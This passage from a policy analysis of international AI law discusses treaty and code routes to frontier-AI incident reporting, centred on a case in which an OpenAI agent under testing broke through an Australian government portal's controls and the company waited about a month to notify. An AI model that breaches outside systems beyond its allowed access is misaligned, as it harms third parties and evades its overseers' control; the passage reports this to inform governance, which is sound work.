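| Break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
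| OpenAI finds it | 19–20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| From discovery to notice | About a day | At least 29 days |
| From the start of the break-in to notice | 9 days | 83 days |

Under Action 4 of the Code, developers should share information about risks with public authorities "as appropriate", and an agent that gets past a government website's controls is that kind of risk. The action covers the whole lifecycle, so it applied even though OpenAI was only testing the model. It is therefore reasonably clear from the text that OpenAI should have shared the information at some point, but the Code sets no deadline, so it doesn't support the claim that 29 days was too long.

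One could argue that a month's silence was not the "responsible information sharing" that Action 4's heading calls for. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". A company needs time to check billions of test records, and a false alarm wastes a government's time. But the delay mattered more in Australia than at Hugging Face, which had discovered the intrusion into its systems on its own. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email. Until the email arrived, the weakness in the portal stayed open to anyone else who found it.

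A 29-day gap is longer than every reporting deadline in the frontier laws of the EU and the three American states, although an incident that hurt nobody might not have met their definitions of a reportable incident. OpenAI's 2025 report under the Hiroshima framework listed whom the company tells about incidents, but the list had no obvious category for an outsider whose computer a model had entered.

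A deadline alone would not have prevented all of the delay, because OpenAI sent its email to Services Australia's inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw it the next afternoon, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard only on 19 September, nine days after the email. The government was responsible for much of that delay, but the choice of inbox probably contributed. The Code doesn't say who should receive such a warning, so it also doesn't support the claim that OpenAI chose the wrong address.

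### What OpenAI changed

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some training and strengthened the isolation of its research computers. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of the models' written reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These rules are much more precise than anything in the Code, and they apply before release, but they are OpenAI's own policy.

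At the hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Kwon apologised and said that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately, even if it had only partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company had told the government of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours. That is one good example, from a company under intense scrutiny. OpenAI was also reviewing its tests going back to November 2025.

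Kwon said he would welcome mandatory reporting because it would set clear expectations. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents, so tests that affect outsiders are a recurring problem, at least for OpenAI. Anthropic told the same committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian cases. Both statements are company testimony, not committee findings.

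### What Australia proposed

The Australian government commissioned a separate "rapid review" of the incident and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November. It published the recommendations but not the findings (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026), so outsiders cannot see how the reviewers judged OpenAI's month of silence or the nine days that followed.

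The third recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that a model's developers did not intend. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese went further, promising that companies will have to tell the government immediately when their models "go rogue", according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. This promise is not yet a legal duty, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations contain no start date. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

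Other proposals address weaknesses that the two cases exposed. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing the Guardian, lists six possible duties for AI companies, including safety controls at every stage of development and deployment, and independent assessment of their models. A duty to have controls at every stage would cover internal tests without any need to argue about human rights. The Australian government also plans to create an AI safety regulator and is considering making it a crime for developers not to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

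According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent broke no current Australian law. That claim calls for some caution, because the same article reports that police had not investigated, as they had received no formal report of a crime. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, which should make them less inclined to wait until they are certain. The government has not decided how soon they must report. It will also have to decide how an Australian regulator can enforce these duties against a company that runs its tests abroad on a model it has never offered in Australia.

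## Could these instruments be made to carry frontier safety obligations?

None of the three texts sets a deadline for reporting a serious incident, so adding one is a good test of whether governments could extend them. Suppose the imaginary company with the software-writing model discovers that someone has copied the model's weights, and a government wants every such company to report a theft to a named authority within 72 hours. The government could try to build that duty on the existing texts or negotiate a new treaty.

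| Route | Who must agree | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Reading severe risks into the Convention's existing duties | Each Party for itself | Parties, once the treaty is in force |
| Stronger national laws and declarations | One state, or the EU | Companies that operate or sell there |
| Amendment to the Convention | The Committee of Ministers and every Party | Every Party |
| Protocol to the Convention | The states that join it | Those states |
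| Hiroshima Code as law, purchasing condition or standard | A legislature, a buyer or a standards body | Companies under that law or contract |
| New treaty | The states that ratify it | Those states |

### Reading severe risks into the Convention

This route needs no new text. If a frontier model helps someone release a deadly pathogen, the victims' right to life is at stake, and Article 4 requires each Party to keep AI activities consistent with its human rights obligations. Article 16 requires measures against the risk that take account of both severity and probability, so a small chance of many deaths may call for stronger measures than a large chance of a minor unfairness. A Party could state in national guidance that assessments of frontier models must cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Conference of the Parties could recommend the same reading to all Parties, since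 the Council of Europe expects it to suggest interpretations of the treaty's terms.

European human rights law supports this reading. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people who lived beside it, two years after experts had warned of the danger. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that the state had violated the right to life. It held that the duty to protect life extends to any public or private activity that may endanger life, and that dangerous activities need rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision. A government that did nothing after seeing test results showing that a model could help build a weapon would be in a similar position. Stoyanova's view that Article 3(1)(b) obliges states to regulate companies also supports this reading.

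The explanatory report is evidence against reading the treaty this broadly. It limits the treaty's purpose to matters within the Council of Europe's mandate and denies any intention to create new human rights obligations. A government could also argue that methane at a rubbish tip is a known danger with a known remedy, whereas experts still disagree about how much a given model would help an attacker.

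But the duty to protect life is not new, and the same report accepts that AI will bring challenges nobody could foresee at the time of drafting. This is a good answer for European Parties, at least where a government has received a specific warning. It is weaker for the United States, which has ratified a UN treaty that protects the right to life, but the United States does not let individuals complain to the UN under that treaty.

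Even in Europe, the argument only produces a duty to take the risk seriously. A regulator could infer from the right to life that the company should guard its weights well, but not a specific requirement such as a 72-hour limit.

### Stronger national laws and declarations

Article 22 allows any Party to give more protection than the Convention requires, so one state can act alone. It could pass a law with the 72-hour deadline, name the office that receives the reports, and amend its declaration on private companies to mention the law. Article 3 lets it change the declaration at any time, and no other state has to agree.

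This is by far the quickest route. New York and Illinois already have 72-hour deadlines in law, although they use their own definitions of an incident. This route also doesn't require the cooperation of the developer's home country. The EU's rules apply to American companies that offer models in Europe, so rules in a few large markets could cover most frontier developers without US federal action.

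A legislature can pass the same law without the Convention, so sceptics will ask what the Convention adds. The states with the most important developers may also be the least willing to use this route. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reports that US negotiators insisted from the beginning that they could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI and for companies acting on behalf of public agencies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed them. Hoxtell, who relies partly on interviews, says the US took this position because Congress was still debating AI and the Biden administration had little authority over private companies. Hoxtell also thinks the United States is highly unlikely to ratify the Convention under the Trump administration.

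The Convention would make a modest contribution. A Party that names a law in its declaration tells the others what it relies on. If it later repealed the law, it would have to amend the declaration openly or explain to the Conference why the law no longer existed. Parties must also report on their measures for companies, and the Council of Europe strongly encourages Parties to invite signatories that have not yet ratified to describe theirs. The United Kingdom, for example, could be asked about its frontier developers before the Convention bound it.

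Under separate national laws, a company might still owe one authority a report within 72 hours, another a report within five days and a third no report. A common deadline would require an agreement between states.

### An amendment or a protocol

An amendment would give every Party the same duty. It would also end their freedom to choose their own measures on this point, so a government could no longer satisfy the treaty by issuing a circular. Differences between legal systems, the usual reason given for that freedom, do not rule out a common reporting deadline, because each state can still decide which office receives the report and what the penalty is.

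Under Article 28 of the Convention, a Party, the Council's Committee of Ministers or the Conference of the Parties may propose an amendment. The Conference gives its opinion on any proposal that is not its own, and the Committee of Ministers may then approve the text. The amendment takes effect thirty days after every Party has accepted it, so the Convention becomes harder to amend as more states ratify it. With five Parties, the 72-hour rule would need five acceptances. If all 21 signatories ratified, it would need 21, including one from Ukraine, whose declaration on private companies names no measures.

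A protocol avoids this veto because it binds only the states that join it. The Convention has no article on protocols, but under its preamble "further instruments" may supplement it on specific issues, and Article 23 requires the Parties to consider "possible supplementation". An earlier Council of Europe draft referred to "further binding or non-binding instruments" on the use of AI in "specific sectors". The adopted wording suits frontier safety better, because the theft of model weights is a specific issue but does not belong to a sector such as health or policing. Dropping "binding or non-binding" probably changes little, since "instruments" covers both treaties and guidelines.

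The Conference may propose an amendment but not approve one, and the treaty does not authorise it to adopt a protocol, although Hoxtell writes that it could potentially adopt either itself. States that wanted a protocol would have to negotiate it, most likely under the Committee of Ministers. The explanatory report makes clear that the Convention should not prevent this, because Article 22 also protects future binding international instruments that go further.

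States may not want such a protocol. According to Hoxtell, government officials broadly resisted prescriptive rules on research during the original negotiations because they feared harming innovation. Companies said little because they saw early on that the treaty would place no new duties on them directly, and far fewer of their representatives attended meetings after the July 2023 draft. A protocol with deadlines for developers would give companies a strong reason to rejoin the negotiations.

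Supporters of a protocol could answer that it does not need many members at first. A small group could agree on the 72-hour rule and a shared list of contact points, show that these are workable for companies, and let others join later. Governments have used a similar method successfully before.

### The ozone treaties as a precedent

In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to study the ozone layer, exchange information and take "appropriate measures" to protect it, but they set no limits on any chemical. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrialised countries to freeze their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and to halve it by the end of the 1990s. Parties also had to report production and trade data each year and restrict trade in these gases with countries that had not joined.

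Three features of the protocol would be useful for AI. First, governments adopted it a year before the Vienna Convention entered into force, so states interested in frontier safety could start drafting before the AI Convention's fifth ratification. Second, the protocol needed ratification by at least eleven parties together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption. An AI protocol could have a similar condition based on where frontier developers are located, so that no government would restrict only its own companies. Third, if the parties cannot reach consensus, they can tighten the cuts by a two-thirds majority without new ratifications. They did so several times in the 1990s.

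The comparison with CFCs fails first on measurement. Inspectors can weigh CFCs and compare a factory's output with its sales, but computing power, the closest equivalent for AI, is a much rougher measure. Trade restrictions would also work less well, because customs officers can stop a tanker of gas but not a copied file. Finally, chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas a developer that has to withhold its most capable model may have nothing comparable to sell.

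The politics are different too. The United States pushed for the Montreal Protocol, and the ozone treaties were open to every state, so the Soviet Union and China could join without an invitation. A protocol to the AI Convention would probably begin without the United States and China. If it required ratification by the states with most of the frontier developers, it might never take effect. Without that condition, it might not cover the companies that matter most.

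A reporting deadline fares better in the comparison than a limit on capabilities would, because nobody has to measure a model to know that 72 hours have passed.

### Making the Hiroshima Code binding

The Hiroshima Code already covers the theft of model weights in general terms. Action 6 deals with securing the weights and Action 4 with telling others about incidents, so a government would mainly need to set a deadline for reporting a theft and specify who should receive the report.

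A legislature could turn these actions into duties for large developers. A ministry could impose similar duties when it buys a model. For instance, a tax office could accept bids only from companies that report to the OECD under the Hiroshima framework, and add a clause requiring notice of any theft within 72 hours. A standards body could translate Action 6 into requirements that an auditor can check, such as limits on who may copy the weights and a way to detect unauthorised copies. Laws and contracts could then refer to the standard.

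The purchasing condition is the most attractive of these options because it may not need a new law and a court can enforce the contract. It would also fit the Convention, since the Council of Europe accepts "co-regulation and industry agreements", compliance mechanisms and standards as possible measures. A Party could therefore name the Code in its declaration on private companies. Companies might accept this more readily than a new set of rules. According to Hoxtell, business representatives in the Convention negotiations mostly wanted consistency with existing frameworks, including the OECD's AI principles, to avoid conflicting obligations.

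Companies accepted the Code's mild wording partly because nobody could sue them over it. If ministries start to use Hiroshima reports as evidence, companies may have lawyers write them and remove anything specific, or may stop filing them. Bogen and colleagues raised a similar concern about more demanding questionnaires.

A government can reduce this danger by keeping the OECD questionnaire voluntary and putting the deadline in the contract or the law. A developer that wanted the tax office's business would then still have to meet the deadline if it left the reporting scheme. But a purchasing condition has no effect on a developer that does not sell to governments, and a small buyer has little bargaining power. If the ambulance service in Accra asked for the same clause, the developer might refuse.

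The G7 could also rewrite the Code, which it has described as a living document. This would require only its members' agreement, not ratification. But there appears to be no official proposal to add deadlines or thresholds to the eleven actions. The 2026 changes were to the OECD's questionnaire. Future versions of the questionnaire could include a question about how quickly companies report a theft, but they could not set a time limit.

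### A new treaty that borrows the lifecycle

In a new treaty, governments could drop the Convention's research exemption and its focus on human rights but keep its most useful idea, that duties apply to a system from design to retirement "no matter which actor is involved". Those words appear only in the Convention's explanatory report. A new treaty could put them in a binding article and add that the lifecycle includes use by the developer's own staff before release. That would settle whether the software company's internal use in April was covered. If the article also named the developer's own tests, it would settle much of the dispute over OpenAI's tests in 2026.

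In 2024 Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention on global AI challenges, with protocols on particular issues. More than 200 public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits to what AI may do, with strong enforcement. Both proposals focus on dangers to the whole world, while the Council of Europe Convention focuses on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This difference is the best argument for a new treaty. Its drafters could write duties for developers directly and invite China from the start.

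The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*, a political science blog article, draws a more pessimistic lesson from the Convention. It suggests that a future United Nations effort may not produce a binding treaty, because negotiators agreed on the Convention only by exempting national security and letting states avoid applying it fully to the private sector. The article compares such an effort with the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. A treaty on frontier AI could likewise attract a hundred members without including any of the leading developers' home countries.

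This is a serious objection to a treaty for all states, but governments could start with a much smaller agreement. Only a few countries have frontier developers, so if two or three of them promised to warn one another about stolen model weights, they would cover more of the danger than fifty states without any such company. The rest of the world would have no say, though, and the agreement would still require the United States and China to want the same thing, which borrowing a good definition of the lifecycle doesn't make more likely.

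### National security and defence

A protocol could not bring national defence under the Convention, because the Council of Europe's Statute excludes defence. The negotiators, however, chose to exempt national security. Hoxtell reports that the Americans wanted national security included in the treaty, partly so that governments with a poor human rights record could not join without accepting limits on their own security activities. The European Commission could not agree, because EU governments had insisted on keeping security and defence out of the AI Act and had given it no mandate to include them in the Convention. States that joined a protocol could narrow the exemption among themselves, but many EU governments would first have to change their position.

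The exemption matters for frontier safety because one set of weights may serve both a hospital and an intelligence service. The company's work for the hospital would stay under the Convention, but the theft is a harder case. If the government suspected a foreign state, it could treat the whole incident as a matter of national security and warn nobody. Secrecy might be sensible in the first days, while investigators were watching the thief. A protocol could require the company to tell a national authority in every case and let that authority delay any wider warning for a limited time.

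### Checking compliance

None of the three instruments has inspectors, which matters more for some duties than for others. A company that hides a theft leaves messages and access logs, and some of its employees know about it, so one whistleblower can expose the breach. A promise not to build a model with certain abilities is much harder to check. Outsiders would need access to data centres, training records and test results, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and they might still disagree about what the tests meant.

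The Council of Europe already has experience with inspections under its 1987 convention against torture, which lets independent experts visit prisons and police cells in the states that have joined. A protocol to the AI Convention could set up a similar committee of experts for frontier developers, with access to incident files and safety tests. Finding and paying suitable experts would be difficult. Hoxtell notes that the Council's budget problems, made worse by Russia's expulsion, raise doubts about its ability to manage the AI Convention over the long term. Non-European states that join must contribute to the costs of the Conference of the Parties, but none has ratified yet.

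Inspections would also be politically difficult, for the same reason the Convention is so flexible. Hoxtell reports that many European governments preferred a treaty that many states would join to a stricter one with few members. The same governments would have to decide whether laboratory visits were worth losing possible members. The visits probably wouldn't be worth it for a reporting deadline, because a rule with weak checks and fifteen members would still produce useful warnings. They probably would be for limits on dangerous capabilities, because a state that doubts its rivals' compliance has a reason to break the limits itself.

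### China and the pace of ratification

China helped adopt UNESCO's Recommendation and could vote on adding a passage about frontier models, but that passage would be voluntary, like the rest of the Recommendation. China could join the Convention only if every Party consented to inviting it. Hoxtell's interviews make this look unlikely for now, because at least some people on the American side saw the treaty as a tool in the contest with China. Other countries may move closer to the Convention. Brazil, Chile, Ghana and South Korea were among those that had shown interest in becoming observers by late 2025.

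China's absence weakens some duties more than others. A limit on what companies may build would be hard to defend in Europe if a Chinese developer could publish the weights of an equally dangerous model. A duty to report thefts would still be worthwhile, even if Chinese developers had no such duty, because other companies could use the reports to look for the same intruder in their own systems.

Slow ratification affects every route that depends on a treaty. The Council of Europe set up its first AI committee in September 2019, and seven years later one signatory had ratified the resulting Convention. Developers release new models every few months. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the Convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but so far mostly symbolic in effect. Governments can take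 credit for signing it without having to change much at home.

Portfolio gives two likely reasons for the delay. One is the ordinary work of ratification, such as parliamentary approval and checks on national law. The other is that ratification would bring the Conference of the Parties into operation, and the Conference could gradually establish what members expect of one another. If this worries governments, talk of adding frontier duties could delay ratification further. Article 28 should give them little cause for concern, because no amendment can bind a Party that has not accepted it, and a protocol would bind only those that join it. Without a Party's consent, the Conference could raise expectations only through non-binding recommendations.

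States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. A few governments could do this with a short protocol on incident reports. Some would need parliamentary approval first, but they would not have to wait for the others.

### Whether broad duties last longer

There is a good argument for keeping the Convention's general wording. Hoxtell considers the treaty robust because it is based on principles and does not depend on a particular technology. A threshold of 10²⁶ calculations might cover ordinary office software by 2035 and miss a small model that can design a pathogen. The duty to assess risks throughout the lifecycle will not go out of date in this way. Hoxtell cites Hanne Juncher, the Council of Europe's human rights director, who says the Council's cybercrime convention has lasted because it is based on rights and principles.

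The 2001 cybercrime convention has lasted, but many of its duties are precise, so it does not quite support leaving the wording general. Its parties must make it a crime to enter a computer system without permission, and each must run a contact point that answers urgent requests from the others day and night. Neither duty depends on a particular kind of computer, so both work as well for cloud servers as they did for office machines in 2001. Governments have also added two protocols to the convention.

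A rule that frontier AI companies must report stolen model weights to a contact point within 72 hours will make sense for as long as models have weights, but the threshold that decides which models it covers will go out of date much sooner. A protocol could therefore contain the duty and leave the threshold to an annex, which the Parties would review every year and change by vote, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol have done with their cuts in ozone-depleting substances.

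If an annex is easy to update, a majority might weaken it after a few elections by raising the threshold until the rule covered hardly any models. The drafters could guard against this by requiring a simple majority to bring more models under the rule and a three-quarters majority to remove any.
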